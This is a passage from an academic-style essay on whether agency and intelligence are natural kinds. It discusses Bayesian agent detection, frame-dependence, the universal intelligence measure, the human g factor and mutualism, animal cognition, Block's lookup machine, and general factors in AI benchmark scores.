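On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns round before reaching it and goes to a different one. It scores 64.5 as a device. As an agent that sticks to one goal, it scores 92.1, because half of its moves look like mistakes. An observer who believes that agents never switch goals should therefore conclude, at odds of about a trillion to one, that the triangle is a device. But it scores 30.3 as an agent that may switch goals, so an observer who allows for switching should conclude that it is an agent, at odds of about 700 trillion to one.

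Both observers saw the same moves, started from equal odds and applied Bayes' rule correctly. The verdict depends on the hypotheses the observer considers, which is a precise form of observer-relativity.

It doesn't follow that the two observers are equally right. The one who allowed for switching gave the actual path a probability about *e*^34 times higher, and would have won easily if they had bet on each move. Dennett's Jones and Brown, by contrast, could both get rich. Allowing for switches improved the agent score by 62 on this path. If the triangle had never switched, allowing for switches would have worsened the score by at most ln 101, or 4.6, over 100 moves.

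An observer could cheat by inventing hypotheses to fit a path after seeing it. But Orseau and colleagues had an independent reason to include switching, because earlier research on how people infer each other's goals had found that people often change goals midway.

Other choices can't be checked this way. If the observer weights descriptions only by length, the possible devices include a general planning program that can work out what to do for any goal. Adding this program to any agent description turns it into a device description that is longer by a fixed amount. That amount limits how strong the case for calling something an agent can get, however long the observer watches. The observer could instead penalize devices for computing time as well as length. But the formula doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues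 suggest compensating by counting the length of a goal twice. Two observers could disagree about these penalties while making nearly the same predictions, and then their dispute would be about the label.

Nobody has shown that the method works far beyond grids. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried a related ratio on Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. They trained some copies with feedback on one random token in each text and others with feedback on every token, as a stand-in for sparse and dense goals. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to distinguish the two groups, even on a second set of mathematics problems. This shows that the kind of training leaves a detectable trace, but it does not show that one model pursues goals more than the other.

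### Does frame-dependent mean arbitrary?

The triangle was a convenient test case partly because everyone could agree where it ended and the grid began. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such agreement is rare. On the definition they adopt, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. They claim that judging each of these four conditions first requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. They also repeatedly call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim.

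The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of them or as part of their surroundings. We are free to choose, and the choice is harmless because, as with the language model and its web browser, it only settles which system we are talking about.

What counts as the source of an action depends on which causes we include. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball can seem to fall by itself if we leave out the ball. Abel and colleagues point out that a method for finding agents in causal diagrams can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another. But some choices of variables are worse than others. A diagram without the wrecking ball leaves out a cause, which anyone can discover by stopping the ball.

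The observer has the most freedom in attributing goals. We can describe a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting to do that. We could even suppose that a system doesn't care about anything, in which case everything it does is equally good by its own standards. To rule out such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or useful explanations, and Abel and colleagues count this principle as part of the frame. The principle isn't arbitrary, because a goal that fits any behavior can't be used to predict what a system will do.

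A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if its rules must change. The word "adaptive" seems to refer to two different properties here, so the disagreement should disappear once people say which one they mean.

The four arguments each show that two frames can lead to different verdicts on the same system, but not that all frames are equally good. Physicists can convert velocities between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame, such as how fast two trains are approaching each other (at everyday speeds). Abel and colleagues offer nothing like this yet, and they leave a precise definition of a frame and a proof of their main claim for future work. They do suggest that we might choose between frames by their power to predict or explain, which would make the choice much less arbitrary than they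 say.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. But velocity depends on a frame without being a matter of perspective. Kagan and colleagues instead classify systems by how they process information. They distinguish systems that merely react, systems that have a memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose own activity changes their rules. Only the last could be agents.

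This doesn't get rid of frames. A computer can store its rules in its memory, so whether its rules or only its memories have changed depends on how we describe it. Even thermostats are hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues use the classical on/off thermostat as an example of a system that merely reacts and the "bang-bang" thermostat as an example of one with a memory, though both just switch the heating on and off. Perhaps they assume that the second remembers whether the heating is already on.

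### Many minds for one machine

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that knowing how a system would behave in every possible situation still leaves an observer with many possible accounts of what the system believes and wants.

In their framework, an observer interprets a system by imagining an environment for it, with a success signal that may go off at any step. The interpretation is permissible if no other behavior would have a better chance of setting off the signal at least once. The imagined environment represents both the system's beliefs and its goal, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. Every system has at least a trivial permissible interpretation, in which nothing it does affects its chance of success.

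Requiring that a system's behavior be the only optimal one does not exclude the trivial cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by the same three authors, proves that this requirement excludes only systems that behave randomly. For any deterministic system, the paper constructs an environment that has a three-quarters chance of signaling success at each step. If the system ever does anything other than what it actually does, it enters a "doom" environment where success is impossible. Only the system's actual behavior is therefore certain to succeed eventually. Breaking the pattern on the tenth step would mean failing about one time in a million, which is enough to make that behavior suboptimal. The result applies even to Dennett's lectern, which can be described as wanting above all to stay where it is.

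Random behavior can't be uniquely best for an agent with unlimited powers, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviors, and at least one of those must do as well as the mixture. But it can be uniquely best for an agent with limited memory. For example, a driver might need the second exit but be unable to remember whether they have already passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, while tossing a coin at each exit works a quarter of the time. So whether a system's behavior looks rational may depend on what limitations the observer attributes to it.

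The way an interpretation changes over time is partly constrained. If an interpretation is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after the system's next action and observation. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also assume it hasn't succeeded yet. This assumption is reasonable for the same reason that someone who needs only one of several letters to arrive should write each new one as if none of the others had got through. If one had, it would make no difference what the new letter said.

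Simon McGregor had also co-written *Agents and Devices*, and the later papers cast doubt on its approach. If every deterministic system is the ideal agent for some task, no special feature of behavior separates agents from everything else. But the earlier method can be defended, because the doom environment contains a complete copy of the behavior it is supposed to explain. Its description is therefore no shorter than a device description, and an observer who favors shorter descriptions will give it very little weight. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't rank one interpretation above another, and doubt that explanations of the doom kind would ever be useful. Their theorems show that consistency with behavior is too weak a test of what a system believes and wants. An observer also has to compare how well each interpretation predicts behavior and how long its description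 is.

### One score for every agent

A triangle that goes straight to a balloon may be an agent, but it isn't a very intelligent one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- π is the agent.
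- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

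Legg and Hutter couldn't give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They halved the weight for each extra bit of complexity, which favors agents that expect simple explanations to be true. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue could do almost nothing else. A crude program that kept a table of which actions had led to reward would score higher.

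The length of a program depends on the language, so the formula is less observer-free than it appears. Legg and Hutter therefore need a "reference machine", an idealized computer that runs the programs. They expected the choice of machine to matter little. Any such machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, so switching machines changes complexities by no more than the interpreter's length, which is usually short. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a change of only ten bits can alter an environment's weight about a thousandfold. If we also rescale the weights to add up to 1, the same change can alter a weight by a factor of at most 4^10, or about a million, according to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

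Much smaller changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments. On one machine, the first has a complexity of 2 bits and the second has 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On another machine, the complexities are swapped.

| | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Intelligence on first machine | Intelligence on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
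| Agent B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.259 |

On the first machine, for example, A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32 = 0.231, more than twice as much as B. On the second, B scores more than three times as much as A, though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this freedom is almost unlimited. Any behavior a computer could produce, including doing nothing, scores as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had earlier designed to get the highest possible score, scores close to zero on some machines while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective". Their method resembles the doom environment. They choose a behavior and construct a machine that gives most of the weight to a world where any agent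 that departs from that behavior never receives another reward.

Once someone has chosen a machine, the score is a matter of fact, so "subjective" may be the wrong word for it. But different machines can rank the same agents differently. An agent that did at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, would rank higher on every machine, but Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does this. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second from the moment they diverge, and another does the reverse. So if we count every environment that a computer could simulate, no ranking of two such agents holds on every machine.

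### Limits in practice

People would choose these rigged machines only to make a point. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that, for any single environment, there is a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. It repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion of using a very simple machine, such as the one with the fewest internal states. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness built a practical test by running random programs on one simple machine. It was the first machine they had tried, and minor modifications to it did not qualitatively change the results. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only that machine and slight variations of it.

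It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt was to weight each machine by how easily others could imitate it, but no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard. Short interpreters don't prevent rigging either. Leike and Hutter describe machines on which AIXI keeps to a chosen behavior unless it expects almost no reward from it. If "almost no reward" means a thousandth of the maximum, the rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. An interpreter in the other direction must include a description of the chosen behavior, which is long for complicated behavior but very short for doing nothing.

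*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) settles for agreement on a machine. If everyone adopts the same minimal machine, the exact choice matters little for the paper's prediction results. Agreement would also make intelligence scores comparable, just as measuring from Greenwich makes longitudes comparable, but it would not show that the chosen machine has any special status in nature.

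In prediction, evidence can correct a bad choice of machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes an ideal predictor that starts with some weight on every machine and shifts the weights as data arrive. The gap between its average error and that of the best possible predictor shrinks to zero as the data grow. Evidence can't correct the intelligence score in this way, because someone fixed its weights in advance. AIXI doesn't always recover from a bad start either, since it may never try the actions that would reveal its mistake.

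*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still uses AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. It accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggests training systems on as much data as can be collected "from interesting sources". It also mentions the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. The objection has some force. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that have less.

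Physicists would look for what stays the same when the frame changes. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies this policy to a theory built on the same mathematics, and counts a result as a prediction of the theory only if it holds on every universal machine. For intelligence, nothing stays the same if we include every possible environment, but the policy can work for a limited list of tests. An agent that earned 0.95 and 1.0 in the two environments above would beat both A and B however the environments were weighted. Someone still has to choose the list, and the uncle and the schoolteacher in Curry's example would choose differently. But if one child did better than another on everything that either adult cared about, the two adults would have to agree about which child was more intelligent.

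## What would make intelligence a natural kind?

A child who does better than another on one mental test will probably do better on the next one too, even when the tests have as little obvious in common as repeating a string of digits and defining words. (The test of herbal knowledge in Usenge was an exception.) Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it is among the most firmly established findings in their field.

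The tendency of these abilities to occur together is also the best evidence that intelligence is a natural kind. A single cause behind them all would explain this tendency, and would justify expecting someone who has solved several sorts of problem to cope with another sort. Charles Spearman proposed such a cause in 1904 and described it as a form of mental energy. Later candidates include brain size, the brain's processing speed, and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it.

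The general factor, g, accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in people's test scores. The rest comes from narrower groups of abilities and from whatever is specific to each test. If g affected every test equally and nothing else connected them, any two tests would have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If someone outscored 84 per cent of people on one test, our best guess would then be that they would outscore about 66 per cent on another.

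General intelligence (g) predicts more than test performance. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) report in *The evolution of general intelligence* that it predicts school achievement, job performance, health and survival, and does so better than specific abilities on their own.

None of this shows that g is a cause. Factor analysis, the statistical method used to derive g, summarizes the correlations among tests, and more than one kind of cause could produce them. The method also captures only differences between people. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no correlations and so no g, but nobody would be less intelligent.

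Genetic evidence has a similar limitation. Estimates of the heritability of IQ usually fall between 50 and 80 per cent, but heritability is the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences. It doesn't tell us how a trait develops, or whether it has one biological cause or hundreds. Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, imagines a population in which everyone with only one arm lost the other in a war. The heritability of having two arms would be zero there, although people grow arms because of their genes.

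### A quantity or a cluster?

Natural kinds are usually categories with members, whereas g is a trait that people have more or less of, like height. The psychologist Nick Haslam thinks that such a trait isn't a kind in the strict sense, and Serpico finds this convincing. For example, psychiatrists ask whether depression is a natural kind, not whether low mood, one of its symptoms, is one.

A quantity can mark out a kind, as Khalidi's example of mass showed. But IQ tests can't show that intelligence marks one out. Everyone who takes an IQ test presumably has some intelligence, so the scores rank people within the supposed kind and don't show where it ends.

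Serpico tries to rescue the idea by treating intelligence as one of Boyd's clusters. The cluster's properties are a person's results on the parts of an IQ test, the mental processes behind those results, and perhaps some genes and features of the brain. The mechanism that keeps them together is g. All humans belong to the kind, even someone with a terrible memory. People with high and low scores have the same mechanism, but it works differently in each.

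One attraction of a cluster is that it can include people who reach the same score by different routes. Suppose two people both have an IQ of 65. One has phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which a substance from ordinary food builds up and harms the developing brain. The other had a head injury. Different causes alone needn't matter, since a kettle at 80 degrees behaves the same way whether gas or electricity heated it. But these two people may not behave the same way. One may struggle mainly with arithmetic and the other with language, in which case a teacher would need to know much more than their score.

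A cluster can include such varied members only if something keeps its properties together, and Serpico doubts that g does. Researchers disagree about whether g corresponds to anything in the mind or brain, and test scores can't show whether it does. If it doesn't, on his account IQ measures a mere collection of properties. He compares looking for genes for general intelligence to looking for genes for how fast animals escape predators. We can measure that speed, but it would make more sense to look for genes that affect the separate traits it depends on. He concludes that psychologists could study specific processes, such as working memory, and needn't treat intelligence as a kind in any sense.

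This conclusion depends on requiring a mechanism. Slater (2015) argues in *Natural Kindness* that a cluster of properties needs only to be stable enough to support inferences, whatever makes it stable. By that standard, the correlations among human abilities may be enough to make intelligence a natural kind, at least in humans, even if nobody ever finds out what g is.

### Correlations without a common cause

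Suppose ecologists compare many lakes and find that those with cleaner water also tend to have more fish and a wider variety of plants. It might be simpler to assume that the plants, the fish and the clean water all help to sustain one another than to look for a single hidden factor that makes a lake good.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose that mental abilities are like this. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies for solving problems, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The researchers call this mutualism. In their model, each ability grows until it levels off, and biology gives it a limit that it would reach if it developed alone. Help from the other abilities takes it beyond that limit. Once growth has stopped, the level *x* of ability *i* is

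*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ × *x*ⱼ, summed over every other ability *j*

where *K*ᵢ is the limit for that ability and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it.

In a simple example with two abilities, memory and vocabulary, each ability adds half of its own level to the other. Each ability has either a low limit (3) or a high limit (6), and each of four people has a different combination of limits.

| | Memory limit | Vocabulary limit | Adult memory | Adult vocabulary |
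|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Cara | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Ben's memory, for example, is 6 + ½ × 8 = 10, and his vocabulary is 3 + ½ × 10 = 8. We can't predict someone's vocabulary limit from their memory limit, but adult memory and vocabulary have a correlation of 0.8. A psychologist who tested these four adults would find a strong general factor, although the model contains no general ability. Ben and Cara would get the same average score for different reasons, as in Serpico's argument.

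Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. When the limits on these abilities were unrelated and the abilities didn't help one another, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When a common factor linked the limits, the correlations were about 0.5. They were also about 0.5 when the limits were unrelated but each ability helped every other a little (*M* = 0.05). A single general factor fitted the results well in the last two cases. Those two models can predict exactly the same correlations, so nobody could use adults' test scores alone to tell them apart, however many people took the tests.

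People who believe that g is a cause can reply that their theory is simpler. For sixteen abilities, it needs sixteen numbers, one for how strongly g affects each ability. A theory in which the abilities help one another could need 240, one for each effect of one ability on another. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that many of those effects could be equal or zero, and that experiments could measure some of them.

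Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of g, found that the tests most closely related to g also tend to be the most heritable, as we would expect if g were a biological trait. This is a harder problem for mutualism. The mutualism model reproduces the result only if the genetic influences on different abilities are slightly correlated, between 0.01 and 0.09. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that this goes against the idea behind their model. The concession matters, but such weak correlations do not amount to a single ability that explains most of the pattern.

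Defenders of g also have a problem, since a century of research hasn't identified the single cause they propose. Working memory is one of the closest matches. Its average correlation with g is 0.72, which means the two share about half their variation. Even a very high correlation wouldn't show that working memory was the cause, because in the mutualism model an ability can be closely related to the general factor if it helps many other abilities or if many others help it.

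The evidence doesn't decide between the two accounts, and both could be partly right. But even if mutualism is correct, intelligence could still be a natural kind. Abilities that strengthen one another are a good example of the mechanisms Boyd had in mind, and they arguably fit the word "homeostatic" better than a hidden quantity does. Without a causal g, we would have to give up the idea that intelligence is one thing in the head, but we could still infer some of a person's abilities from their other abilities.

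### Mice, apes and the rest of the animals

If intelligence is a kind that extends beyond human beings, we might expect other animals' abilities to be correlated too. Burkart and colleagues reviewed the research on this question. They distinguish general factors within a species, which concern differences between individuals, from general factors across species, which concern differences between species.

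The best evidence within a species comes from mice. Researchers give them batteries of up to eight tasks, such as learning a route through a maze and telling odors apart. A general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in their performance, not far from the human figure. Mice that score highly on this factor also do better on separate tests of reasoning, including one where they must work out what an unfamiliar item means by ruling out the familiar ones.

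The results for great apes conflict. One team gave physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no general factor in either group. Another team gave most of the same tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found one, then found it again when retesting 86 of the animals two years later. The first study isn't strong evidence that chimpanzees lack a general factor, since it didn't find one in human children either.

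Comparisons across species produce larger general factors. In an analysis of nine kinds of laboratory task, a single factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings among 24 groups of primates. In another study, one factor explained 65 per cent of the variation in how often 62 primate species were recorded inventing new behaviors, using tools, deceiving one another and so on. Both factors were related to brain size. But when researchers analyzed 99 individual animals from seven species together, they found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suspect that individual scores were too noisy and that some of the species were too similar.

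The journal printed the review with replies from other scientists, many of whom accepted the correlations but disputed what they meant. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch pointed out that random mutations usually do harm, and that a mutation affecting several abilities will probably harm all of them. Individuals with more mutations would therefore do worse on most tests, even in a species with no general intelligence. Franck Ramus argued that a single gene often influences several brain functions, and that each brain function influences several abilities. The correlations could then arise even in a mind made entirely of modules, separate mechanisms that each evolved to solve a particular problem.

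In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) question the data from wild primates. Observers of large groups see more animals at once than observers of small ones, and so will record more of every behavior, including tool use and deception. Species that live in larger groups would then seem better at all of these things, even if the abilities were unrelated.

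Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina raised the most direct problem for the view that intelligence is a cluster of traits. They cited research on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behavior was unrelated to innovation, problem-solving ability and brain size. If the supposed parts of general intelligence are unrelated in this way, there may be no cluster to explain.

Burkart and colleagues agreed that g probably doesn't reduce to any one psychological or biological trait, but replied that natural selection could favor it anyway, so their claim about evolution doesn't depend on how the correlations arise. That seems fair, but how they arise does matter to whether intelligence is a natural kind. A car with rusty doors is more likely to have worn brakes because both are signs of age, not because doors and brakes share a general ability. If harmful mutations explain why a mouse that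 is bad at mazes is also bad with odors, the correlation is more like the one between the doors and the brakes. That explanation would also give us no reason to expect the same pattern in anything without genes.

Burkart and colleagues suggest a way to test this. If poor health or mutations are responsible, all of an animal's abilities should be correlated, including its specialized, inborn skills. If general intelligence is responsible, correlations among the inborn skills should be weaker, because animals don't need general intelligence to acquire them.

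### The machine that looks up its answers

Test scores show how well an animal performs a task, but not how it does it. A digging wasp measures a hole before placing a larva and some prey inside, which looks like careful planning. But if someone interrupts the wasp at any stage, it has to restart the whole routine.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers writing out every sensible conversation that two people could type to each other in an hour and storing them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could discuss any subject as sensibly as its programmers could, but only by matching strings of letters. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the process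 that produces it.

Like Dennett's puppets, the machine would be as predictable from the intentional stance as a real person, so it poses the same problem for an account based only on patterns in behavior.

A common reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose, very conservatively, that the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn. After thirty turns there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of remarks, and the machine must store a reply for each. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

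This reply is a good defense of conversation as a test of intelligence. If something can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever we choose, it can't be using a complete table of answers, so it must produce them in some more efficient way. But this doesn't refute Block, who was asking what intelligence is, not how to detect it. Two properties can differ even if everything that has one also has the other, as with having a heart and having kidneys.

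Smaller lookup tables do exist. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings. A program with access to these tables can play such endings better than any grandmaster just by looking up each position. With an eighth piece on the board, the tables contain no answer, but the grandmaster can still find a sensible move. An observer who had watched only seven-piece endings couldn't have predicted this difference, but someone who knew how each player chose its moves could. A practical reason to care about mechanisms, then, is that knowing them helps us predict what a system will do in untested situations.

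Even so, Block's argument supports only part of the natural kind view. It shows that one way of producing sensible behavior doesn't seem to count as intelligence, but not that the ways that do count have anything in common.

### Which processes count?

Some philosophers have looked for a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that every cognitive process meets and nothing else does. Cognition is broader than intelligence, since remembering where you left your keys is cognitive but doesn't take especially much intelligence. But intelligence presumably requires cognition, so such a mark would at least narrow the search for what intelligent things have in common.

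Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that nobody can currently supply a mark of the cognitive. Everyone agrees that remembering is cognitive and sneezing isn't, but they disagree about whether plants and bacteria have cognition, which is the sort of question a mark is meant to settle. Some philosophers rely on intuition and simply assert, for example, that cognition must involve representations (internal states that stand for things in the world). But intuition is a poor guide to natural kinds. People used to think jade was a single mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite.

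Cognitive science doesn't settle the question either, because it is divided into rival traditions. Some treat cognition as the manipulation of symbols, others as activity in networks loosely modeled on the brain. Others treat it as a form of prediction, or as the behavior of a whole system that can include the body and its surroundings. Each implies a different mark of cognition. Facchin thinks all of them are making progress by their own standards, which leaves no good reason to prefer one mark to the rest.

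He is right to limit this conclusion to the present. Chemists could tell gold from lead long before anyone knew about protons, so the lack of an agreed definition doesn't show that there is no kind to define. But those chemists had reliable tests for gold and mostly agreed about which samples passed, whereas cognitive scientists don't yet agree about whether plants are intelligent.

In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina thinks that biologists should stop trying to divide animals into the intelligent and the unintelligent. She describes a chicken that played tic-tac-toe against customers in amusement arcades in the 1970s and seldom lost. The chicken only pecked a switch when a light flashed, and an electronic circuit chose the moves. According to what Halina calls the Standard View, many animals are rather like this chicken, because they seem clever but depend on inborn routines or simple associations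 between events, and they fail when conditions change. On this view, other animals, such as humans, are intelligent because they can imagine, plan and reason about causes.

Halina rejects this division because inborn tendencies and learned associations often help make behavior flexible. She discusses a raven that wants food hanging from a branch on a long string. It pulls up a length of string with its beak, steps on it, and repeats this until it can reach the food. The raven could have an inborn tendency to pull at things and also learn from seeing the food get closer. In that case, neither "understanding the problem" nor "following simple routines" would describe it well.

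Halina treats "intelligence" as an umbrella term that directs researchers to a broad range of phenomena but is too general for detailed scientific work. She recommends studying more specific capacities, such as learning and problem solving, and comparing species along many dimensions instead of one. She also recommends studying the distinctive ways animals perform a task, not just whether they succeed. The digging wasp illustrates why, since interrupting it once reveals more about how its behavior works than watching any number of successful burials.

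The positive manifold in humans is compatible with all of this. It shows that abilities are correlated among members of one species, who have similar brains and grow up in broadly similar ways. Finding that the same abilities are correlated in animals as distantly related as ravens and octopuses would be stronger evidence against Halina.

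## Do AI systems show one general ability?

A language model is much less like a human than a raven or an octopus is. It has no genes, so harmful mutations can't explain any correlations among its abilities. If intelligence is a natural kind that includes machines, those abilities should still be correlated. Models that are good at mathematics should tend to be good at programming and law too, and a model's scores on some tests should predict its scores on others.

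### From a table of scores to a general factor

Researchers look for a general factor in AI models much as psychologists do in people. They make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), then rescale the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. Next, they find the weighted total of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, called the first principal component. If every benchmark has a positive weight in this total, and the total captures most of the variation, they treat it as a general factor.

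How much it captures depends on the correlations. If there are *k* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, then

share of variation captured = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

If five benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.71, the first principal component explains 77 per cent of the variance in scores. It would still explain 20 per cent if the benchmarks were unrelated, because any weighted total of the scores captures some of the variance. Factor analysis, a closely related method, is designed to exclude variance specific to each test, so its percentages are usually a little lower.

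In 2024, Ilić and Gignac applied factor analysis to the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between a benchmark and their general factor was 0.81, so the factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores (0.81 squared). Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had measured "achievement" because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

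In 2023, Burnell and colleagues studied only 29 models and found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modeling, although comprehension was moderately correlated with the other two. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used a few underlying components to describe about 100 public models. They then used these components to predict, from scores on simpler tests, how well models such as GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks.

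Newer studies find even larger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found that the first component captured 90 per cent of the variation, but had complete scores for just 19 models on five benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science.

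The human figure is about 40 per cent, but the higher figure for language models doesn't necessarily show that they have more of a general ability than we do. The models differ from one another far more than the people in a typical study, who are all adults or all children of a similar age.

### Why the scores rise together

Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, to the reasoning models that appeared from September 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. Between those releases, developers improved their models at almost everything, so a general factor could reflect overall progress rather than a single ability. A psychologist who tested four-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds together would also find a very large general factor, and it would correlate with shoe size because both increase with age.

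Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark were rising, and checked whether each model scored higher or lower than its release date predicted. Release date explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. But models that scored higher than predicted on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others, and the first component captured 77 per cent of the remaining variation.

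Some differences of the shoe-size kind remain. Developers often release a small, cheap model alongside a large one, and use different amounts of computation to train them. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text and use the same basic design, the transformer, and their developers know in advance which benchmarks outsiders will use to judge them. Several benchmarks may also test the same thing under different names.

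Whether these causes count against a natural kind depends on how they work. Computing power could be part of the mechanism that Boyd's account requires if a larger model learns everything better. But suppose a rich developer buys a collection of mathematics problems, hires programmers to write coding exercises and pays lawyers to mark legal answers. Its models would beat a poorer rival's in all three subjects, but we would have no reason to expect them to do better in a fourth subject that nobody had paid for.

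Both explanations predict the same correlations among the subjects that developers train for, so we can't tell from a table of scores which is right, just as we can't use one to decide between g and mutualism in people.

Krakauer also looked for specialization beneath the general factor. After he subtracted the factor from each model's scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs between abilities, but the subtraction itself produces most of this result. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25.

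Two correlations stayed clearly positive, and these are more informative. Competition mathematics went with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic went with programming.

The general factor may also have weakened over time. Krakauer repeated the analysis for models released in different periods, using four of the five benchmarks:

| Release date | Models | Variation captured by the first component |
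|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that reasoning models added a new dimension, because they improved more at hard problems than at recalling facts. That is plausible, but four models are too few to show it. With only four, the first component must capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and it will usually capture much more.

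### Can one number predict the rest?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to place every model and every benchmark on a single scale. Several of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and now publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

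where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

They estimated a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, the formula predicts scores of 39 per cent for GPT-4o and 79 per cent for GPT-5. Because each model has the same *C* on every benchmark, the formula can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. This was essential because the data had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

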